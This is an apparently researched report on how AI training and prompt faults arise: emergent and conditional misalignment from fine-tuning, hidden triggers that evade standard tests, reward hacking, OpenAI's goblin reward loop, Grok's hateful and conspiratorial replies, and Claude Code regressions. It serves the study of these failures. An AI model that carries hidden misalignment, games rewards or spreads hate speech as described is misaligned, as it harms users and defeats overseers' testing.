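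Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. The pattern did not appear when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character. Changing the format of the data while keeping its content, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

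The correlation probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, since Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. But a whole new character should show up more evenly than this. The steering experiments show that persona features can produce the behaviour, but not how much of it they explain after an actual fine-tune. Distance may be the more useful finding for developers, because it suggests which subjects to test first.

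None of this research reproduces the April update. Most of the experiments used deliberately bad answers from a single field, while OpenAI was trying to improve a general assistant. When Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, a more realistic fault, they found more deception but no broad misalignment. Still, the experiments support testing an update for unintended changes in behaviour.

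### How little retraining undoes it

The damage can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o trained on 6,000 insecure coding examples and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or 120 examples by their count, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level.

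The content of the retraining examples may matter less than the source of the corrections. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an experiment that retrained a misaligned model on 800 of the unsafe examples that had caused its misalignment. This time the model learned to match the probabilities that a well-behaved model gave to each token in those examples, and its misalignment fell to near zero.

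Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with such results. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model. They worked mainly with one model and one dataset, so their finding doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but it suggests that some quick fixes may depend on superficial features of the data.

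Retraining can also leave a fault that ordinary tests don't find. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code training data, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave none.

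Mixing good examples with bad ones hid the problem more thoroughly. When the training data was 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions but 22.3 per cent with the Python prompt. A tester who did not know what the bad examples looked like could easily judge such a model safe. A rollback avoids this problem because the earlier weights never went through the bad training.

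## A reward that outlived its purpose: the goblins of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within a week. A later training fault took months to become obvious and seems to have passed from one model to the next. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, ChatGPT used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors more and more often. One answer included the phrase "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

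OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy system prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed it to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI also trained the model for this personality, using a reward signal that applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The company unintentionally gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

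### From a few odd words to a reward signal

OpenAI found the first clue while investigating GPT-5.1's verbal tics, after users complained that the newly launched model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI says the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

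No test score had fallen and no training metric had jumped. A habit this rare is also hard to find by asking questions. If 1 answer in 1,000 contains a goblin, a tester who asks 100 questions has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of experiments with OpenAI's models, run after the story became public, in which simple one-question chats produced no unprompted goblins. ChatGPT has enough traffic for OpenAI to count rare words reliably, but someone first has to suggest which words to count.

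GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026. A user called pants2 started a thread about it on the forum Hacker News, titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One commenter suggested that phrases like "gremlins in the machine" express a complicated idea in a few words, so a model that often has to explain things might well start using them. This could explain why the words were there for a reward to amplify, but not why they became so much more common from one version to the next.

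OpenAI investigated again and found the creatures concentrated in conversations that used the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions. The other 97.5 per cent of responses contained the remaining 33.3 per cent. Dividing each share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between the two rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

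If a million responses contained 3,000 goblins, the 25,000 Nerdy responses would have 2,000 of them, or 80 per 1,000 responses. The other 975,000 responses would have the remaining 1,000, or about 1 per 1,000.

OpenAI argues that mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly if the model had picked up a fashion from the internet. A ratio of 78 to 1 makes it sensible to look at Nerdy first, but it doesn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy prompt might bring out goblins even in a model that had never been rewarded for them, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. Because the figure counts mentions, a small number of goblin-filled conversations could also raise the ratio. A third of the mentions appeared in responses to people who weren't using Nerdy.

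The evidence about training came from an audit of the rewards. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21 (16 out of 21). If there were 21 independent datasets, each equally likely to go either way, the creature answers would tend to score higher in 16 or more of them only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

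So the leaning was probably real, though the percentage doesn't show how large it was. The reward may have responded to playfulness, which OpenAI wanted from Nerdy, rather than to the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

This does not explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary answers, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased in answers given with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without it.

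A fault can become more common everywhere and still look just as concentrated if the rates with and without the prompt rise by the same relative amount. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 20 to 60 per 1,000 answers and the rate without it tripled from 0.25 to 0.75, the ratio would be 80 to 1 before and after.

Such a spread is plausible because the same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. A training step that makes "goblin" more likely after the prompt also changes weights that the model uses without it, and a reward that applies only to Nerdy answers can't penalise goblins anywhere else. But the goblin rates with and without the prompt rose during the same training, so something else in it could have raised both. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI reports no such run and says only that the evidence taken together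 "suggests" transfer from Nerdy.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions, with goblins as one of four test habits. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on generated answers that always included the word "Goblin". They trained separately under each of 15 system prompts, then measured how often each resulting model mentioned goblins under the other prompts. They measure narrowness as the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under the others. A model that mentions goblins in 70 per cent of answers under its training prompt and 10 per cent elsewhere has a narrowness of 60.

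The goblin habit spread widely when learned under "You are a helpful assistant" but spread little when learned under some other prompts. The researchers could partly predict this by measuring, before fine-tuning, how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no added system prompt. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the habit tended to be. The average correlation across the four habits was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

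On that basis, a distinctive persona like Nerdy should have contained the goblin habit fairly well. In one experiment, a goblin habit learned under a "playful" prompt had a narrowness of 61.9. The model's training history made a large difference, however. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it the same habit under another prompt, average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. Part of this drop is unsurprising, since the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary answers. But narrowness also fell, though by less, when the first round taught a different habit.

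OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, so the two-round result may be the closer comparison. It is still a rough one, because Zhao and colleagues used example answers that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's reward acted on a word that appeared occasionally.

The same researchers also tested whether a training penalty for changes to a chosen reference persona could stop a habit from spreading. In a reinforcement learning experiment on reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, the penalty cut the cheating rate from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. They don't report using the penalty on goblins in reinforcement learning.

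### How one model's answers train the next

OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. It has five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts, the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning.
4. OpenAI uses some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage of post-training.
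5. The model that trains on the examples produces the word even more readily.

The fourth step can carry the fault into a new model, where it may no longer depend on Nerdy. If a playful answer goes into the fine-tuning data without the prompt that led to it, the next model learns to write that way for anyone.

A simple calculation shows why it isn't enough to break the loop in one place. Suppose each model starts with its predecessor's rate of goblins, because it trains on the predecessor's answers, and the reward then doubles that rate. A rate of 1 per 1,000 answers becomes 2, then 4, then 8. If the developers now remove the reward but keep the old answers, the next model stays at 8. If they remove the old answers but keep the reward, the goblins start multiplying again from a lower level. (The real rates and rewards are unknown, and the real data mixes answers from many sources.)

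When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

This looks like inheritance, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been part of its own reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from the old answers and how much from the reward.

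### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A word like "goblin" is easy to search for, but a model can also pick up a trait from another model's writing that never refers to it. Cloud and co-authors showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model some trait, such as a preference for an animal, through fine-tuning or a system prompt. The teacher then writes unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that might refer to the trait. They fine-tune a "student" model on what remains. A control student gets the same kind of material from a model without the trait, and both students answer neutral questions.

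In one version, the teacher's prompt describes it as obsessed with cats, and the student trains on sequences like "845, 778, 982". When asked for its favorite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another group later found it in one of Google's Gemma 3 models.

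*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a likely reason. It reproduces the effect and traces it to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Students trained on numbers from a teacher pushed in this direction chose cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. Removing the direction from the training data prevented the transfer. The same direction may not represent cats in an unrelated model, which would explain why the teacher and student usually need to derive from the same one.

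Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers. The steering study got its result at several LoRA settings, but that doesn't answer the objection, because all of them use LoRA. The GPT-4o results don't answer it either, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the objection is right, subliminal learning may matter much less when a company retrains all of a model's weights.

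The goblin loop doesn't depend on any of this, because its examples contained the word "goblin", and a model that imitates them will learn to use it whether or not it is related to the model that wrote them. Developers can also find such examples with a word search, which can't detect a trait carried by lists of numbers. Even a test of the trained student can miss a hidden trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a student whose teacher favoured emerald might come to favour another colour.

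If subliminal learning occurs in full-scale training, some of the habit of mentioning creatures could survive a filter that removes every mention of goblins from the training data. Nobody has shown this. The experiments fine-tune a student model on the output of one biased teacher model, while commercial models train on much more mixed data.

### Too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, soon after it launched GPT-5.4. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66 per cent. OpenAI reports a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and attributes it to retiring the personality. But this only removed the prompt that brought out the most goblins, and the model's weights still made it prone to mention them.

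For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 was already too far along for these changes to help, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. Rolling back to GPT-5.4 would not have helped much, because it had the same habit. Going back to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have meant giving up about half a year of improvements to remove a mostly harmless tic.

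OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions instead. Willison (2026) reproduces it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The public found it quickly because OpenAI posts the Codex instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* explains. Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, credits a Reddit post with drawing attention to the line. OpenAI published its account the same week, more than five months after launching GPT-5.1.

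The account includes a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins. Anyone who runs it gets the same weights with no instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures. The same is presumably true for developers who use GPT-5.5 with their own instructions.

### Whether later models still do it

According to Mother Jones, Sam Altman joked at the time that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI has since released several models, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody seems to have published a count of creature words for any of them.

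Complaints about these models mostly concern other things. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed research and user comments up to 1 October. They cite a user who found Astra's prose dense and hard to read, and warn that there are few comparable measurements of the newest models. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, written for the marketing firm Graphite, found that Astra uses well-known signs of AI writing 29 per cent less often than human writers do, but describes what things are not at 12 times the human rate. In August, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described a new habit of unprompted swearing. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative reactions to the November version, chiefly because it is poor at working out what users want.

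The habit has probably faded, since the reward is gone and people now know to look for goblins. A lack of complaints wouldn't confirm this, because few people complained about GPT-5.1's goblins when the word was already nearly three times as common as before. A proper check would ask GPT-5.5 and its successors the same questions, with no instruction about creatures, and count the creature words in their answers. It would need a large sample, because at 1 goblin per 1,000 answers, 10,000 questions would produce only about ten.

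## System prompts: Grok in May and July 2025

A line of text like the one OpenAI used to keep goblins out of Codex's answers can also introduce a fault. Twice in 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave this as the reason its chatbot Grok had gone wrong. Both failures occurred in the version that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. Users tag @grok in a post, often to ask if something is true, and the bot replies in public. Grok is also available in private chats and through an API, but the bot on X has its own system prompt.

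### An unauthorised edit in May

For a few hours on Wednesday 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists baseball, animals and taxes among the subjects users had asked about. One user wanted to check a baseball pitcher's reported pay and got a paragraph about attacks on South African farmers. The reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" but cited a court ruling that rejected it, so the fault affected Grok's choice of subject more than its judgment of the claim.

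xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had skipped the company's normal code review, as BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports.

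A similar incident occurred in February, when an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, told critics that the employee had meant to help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. Users spotted the line because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," Babuschkin wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

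That month, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI did not say whether the same edit was responsible (The Decoder, 2025).

### Old instructions return in July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend the company added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the bot's code upstream of the model. The update unexpectedly added a set of retired instructions to the model's input.

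The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" (after a video game villain) and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind "anti-white" activism. Some of the worst replies were about a troll account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, which had mocked children killed in a Texas flood. xAI noticed the problem that morning and switched off the bot at about 3:13 PM, according to a copy of its statement on *Groks instructies*. The update had been live for 16 hours.

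The statement lists eleven restored instructions. Some seem harmless, such as replying in the same language as the post. Others told Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for saying what you think without apology) and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time. It blamed three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes in full:

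- The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third told it to reply "just like a human", to be engaging and not to repeat information from the original post.

xAI said that these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever the user already leaned towards, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

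### How a few lines can change every reply

The model computes every probability from text that includes the system prompt, so a new sentence in the prompt can affect every token of every reply. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). An instruction makes some replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

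The effect of the restored lines depends on the rest of the text. To simplify, suppose there are only two possible replies, one ordinary and one hateful, and the restored lines raise the score of the hateful one by 3. Under the softmax formula at temperature 1, this multiplies its odds by $e^3$, or about 20. Its probability might rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000 in a thread about gardening, and from 5 per cent to 51 per cent in a thread already full of abuse. The fault therefore shows mainly in abusive threads, even though every conversation has the same instructions.

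The line about tone would strengthen this effect, because it instructs the model to match the thread. Grok's own replies then become part of the thread, so one hateful reply makes another more likely. The May edit instead gave Grok a particular subject to discuss, which is why that subject turned up in threads about baseball.

Grok did copy users' tone at other times. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from Grok conversations on X between March and early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, as toxic. The researchers read these and found two common patterns: users had asked Grok to play a character, or Grok had copied a user's hostile tone. They consider 0.09 per cent a minimum because X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. X probably did remove them, since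 the classifier found no identity attacks in a period that includes 8 July.

One of the insulting replies in the dataset discusses an event of 17 March, well before the July update. Grok's weights may already have inclined it to such language, but it may also have been using some of the July instructions in March, since xAI called them deprecated.

### Was it the prompt or the weights?

xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". On 12 July, the date on xAI's statement, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative reproduces his post, in which he also promised that the next foundation model would be much better. A foundation model is the product of pretraining, so Musk was blaming the weights.

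Both explanations could be right, because the restored instructions could have triggered a tendency that the weights already had. xAI was explaining what changed on the night of 7 July, and Musk was explaining why he found it hard to write a prompt that avoided both "woke" answers and MechaHitler.

Some outsiders doubted that a prompt could have caused Grok's behavior. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Grok No*, was very confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Neither ran a test, and both commented before xAI disclosed the other instructions. They were probably right to doubt the line they had seen. xAI removed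 it on 8 July, but its revised prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support. That would be an odd choice if the company's experiments had found that line to be the cause.

The restored instructions were old, which also suggests that they caused the failure only in combination with something else. If an earlier Grok ran on them without praising Hitler, either the rest of the prompt or the weights must have changed since then.

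It isn't certain which weights the bot was using. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports a guess by Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI had put Grok 4 on X before announcing it on 9 July. Walls noticed that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4 also seemed to identify with Musk. This is thin evidence, but xAI's statement doesn't name the model.

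### The test that would decide it

An experimenter could run the same hostile threads through Grok's weights and another company's weights, with and without the restored instructions:

| | Grok's weights from 8 July | Another company's weights |
|---|---|---|
| With the restored instructions | Antisemitic replies on X | No published test found |
| Without them | Problem resolved, according to xAI | No published test found |

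If the other company's model also praised Hitler under these instructions, the instructions would be enough to cause the fault in more than one model. If only Grok did, its weights would be part of the cause. If Grok did it without the instructions, xAI's explanation would be wrong.

The result might not divide neatly between prompt and weights. Suppose Grok gives hateful replies in 20 per cent of these threads with the instructions and 0.1 per cent without them, while the other model gives them in 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The instructions then add 19.9 percentage points in Grok and 0.9 in the other model. The 19-point difference appears only when Grok's weights and the instructions are combined, so it can't be meaningfully divided between them.

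xAI ran the left-hand column. It tested changes to the instructions, then deleted the restored set and simulated the threads that had caused trouble. It published no figures, though, and outsiders can't repeat the work without the weights and the rest of the bot's software. The company also said that no other service using its models had gone wrong, and Mowshowitz found no reports of trouble in private Grok chats. This fits a fault in the bot's instructions, provided that the private version used the same weights. Private chats also contain no hostile threads from strangers, and the public can't see them.

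Nobody seems to have published the other half of the test, running xAI's July instructions on another company's model. In the nearest experiment, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the New York Times ran several of Grok's past system prompts through its API and asked 41 political questions. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but with the prompt of 6 July it said the left was associated with more incidents. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

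So a prompt can change Grok's political answers substantially, though apparently more on some subjects than others. The Times did not test for antisemitic replies or use hostile threads.

Other tests compared Grok with its competitors. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* describes how Hadas Gold, the correspondent, tried to get antisemitic remarks out of Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and after some effort got Grok to adopt a "white nationalist tone". In January 2026 Tom's Guide reported that Grok ranked last of six models in an Anti-Defamation League audit of how well they identify and counter antisemitic and extremist content. These results make it plausible that Grok's weights contributed to the July failure. But the models may also differ in their system prompts and filters, and neither test used the July instructions.

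The restored instructions were very likely the trigger, given the timing and xAI's own experiments. How much the weights added is still unknown.

### "MechaHitler" returns through web search

Grok 4 soon had a related fault. When users asked only for its surname, it consistently answered "Hitler", according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. xAI explained on 15 July that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme.

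A chatbot with web search receives the results as more text in its input. The July replies had produced a great many jokes and news stories about Grok, and these now reached the model as apparent evidence about itself. xAI had deleted the instructions that it blamed for the original replies, but it couldn't delete what other people had written about them. Any copy that ran the same search could find the same pages. (Later models may also meet these pages in pretraining, if developers don't filter them out.)

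Search caused a second problem. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. Simon Willison, quoted by Gizmodo, doubted that anyone had told Grok to do this. He thought it had inferred the behavior from Musk's ownership of xAI.

xAI again turned to the system prompt. Willison (2025) found the new lines on GitHub. One tells Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked". Another says that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Like the goblin line in Codex, these lines help only where they are in the prompt.

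### Spread, repair and the published prompts

xAI described no gradual rollout in either incident, unlike OpenAI with the flattering GPT-4o. Because Grok's replies were public, users could see the faults and share them within hours. In July xAI's staff noticed the replies in the morning but left the bot running until after 3 PM, so at least three hours passed between discovery and shutdown.

Both faults were quicker to fix than a fault in the weights would be. The "white genocide" replies stopped within a few hours. In July, xAI switched off the bot, then found and deleted the restored instructions. It could not fully reverse the effects because people had already copied the replies.

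xAI says it already tested the bot before July, including its system prompt, whenever it connected a new model. The July fault arrived through a code update instead, and apparently escaped those tests. Afterwards the company rebuilt the system that had added the old instructions. It also introduced more monitoring and more checks before release, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

Users found the bad instruction in February by reading the published prompt, but in July the published prompts may have misled them. Some saw on GitHub that xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line and concluded that this line was the cause. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find the instruction about offending politically correct people in the history of the published prompts. He recommended that xAI, which was updating the collection by hand, automate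 the updates. Automatic updates might still have missed the instruction, because the July code added its instructions separately. To expose such a fault, a company would have to publish the complete instructions as the model receives them.

Other companies have also had prompt faults, such as the one-line length limit in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in spring 2026. Grok failed publicly again in August 2026, when it gave users gibberish, mainly on its Grok Lite web platform. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that xAI called this a temporary bug and has since fixed it, but gives no cause. Gibberish is more typical of broken sampling code or a faulty kernel than of a badly chosen instruction.

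## Settings, memory and one line of instruction: Claude Code in March and April 2026

When a coding assistant gets somewhat worse at its job, the failure is harder to notice than Grok's praise of Hitler, which anyone could see was wrong. In spring 2026 Anthropic took more than six weeks to find and fix the problems that Claude Code users were complaining about.

Claude Code is a program that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model works through tool calls, which are requests to read a file, edit it or run a command, and the program carries them out. On 23 April Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in this program and two related products:

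| Change | In service | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The API and the inference layer, which runs the weights, were working normally. A developer who called the same models from other software would not have seen any of these faults.

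### Less reasoning by default

Current Claude models write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more tokens, which count towards a subscriber's usage limit. Claude Code sends the effort level with every request, using the default if the user hasn't changed it.

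The default effort level was high when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default on 4 March and explained the change in a dialog box. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, called medium effort a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users.

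Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately, and the software worked as intended. Users could go back to high effort with one command. Anthropic added startup notices and an on-screen selector to make this clearer, but most people stayed on medium. One person who replied to Cherny noticed the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and lost about a day of work. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff" and says it reversed it on 7 April.

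Anthropic's release notes suggest a slower reversal. The 7 April entry in *Changelog* (2026) lists a return to high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who connect through an API key or a cloud platform, but it does not mention Pro and Max, the plans for individuals. *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) lists the move from medium to high for those plans about two weeks later. The same line appears in the notes for version 2.1.117, one version after the one that supposedly completed all the repairs. Unless these notes describe a change that had already happened, many individual subscribers stayed on medium effort until after 20 April.

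### How a session lost its reasons

The caching change was meant to help people who return to an old session. The server normally reuses its stored intermediate results for everything except the latest message. Claude Code's stored results expire after an hour without activity, so the next message makes the server process the whole conversation again. Cherny explained in a Hacker News thread started by the user 6keZbCECT2uB that, in an extreme case, a single message could send more than 900,000 tokens to be processed and use up a significant part of the user's limit.

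Anthropic decided to shorten that first request by leaving out old reasoning. The messages, edits and tool results would stay, and the program would then go back to keeping all new reasoning. But the version it released on 26 March never switched the deletion off. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, every later request included an instruction for the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning.

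The following made-up session shows the effect, simplified to one block of reasoning per turn. The user takes a two-hour break after turn 2.

| Turn | What the model does | Earlier reasoning it should receive | What it receives with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that the shop's prices are rounded too early | None | None |
| 2 | Writes a second rounding function, because invoices need the old one | Turn 1 | Turn 1 |
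| 3 | Makes the refund page use the new function | Turn 2 | Turn 2 |
| 4 | Adds a test | Turns 2 and 3 | Turn 3 |
| 5 | Tidies up the code at the user's request | Turns 2, 3 and 4 | Turn 4 |

At turn 5 the conversation still shows that the model wrote a second rounding function, but the program has stopped sending the reasoning from turn 2 that explained why. The new function now looks like a needless duplicate, so the model may delete it and bring back the original fault. If the user complains, the model may work through the rounding problem from scratch. Users did report forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

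The loss could also happen mid-task. A message sent while the model was using a tool started a new turn, and the program dropped reasoning the model had written for the current task. The model kept working with less and less of a record of why it had chosen its approach.

The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. The program removed something from the earlier text on every turn, which stopped the server from reusing its stored results. Anthropic thinks the extra processing explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

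Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, are routine for some people. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post named after Anthropic's, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

### Why engineers could not reproduce the bug

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. The bug appeared only when someone left a session idle for more than an hour and then continued it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only inside Anthropic, so staff were not using quite the same system as customers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it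 even when they tested public versions of the program.

An engineer could therefore have followed a customer's steps and seen nothing wrong. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. If customers had the same display change, most of their command-line sessions were presumably unaffected too, but Anthropic has not said how many sessions the bug affected.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to the related code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic tested only one bug, which it already knew about, and the test doesn't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

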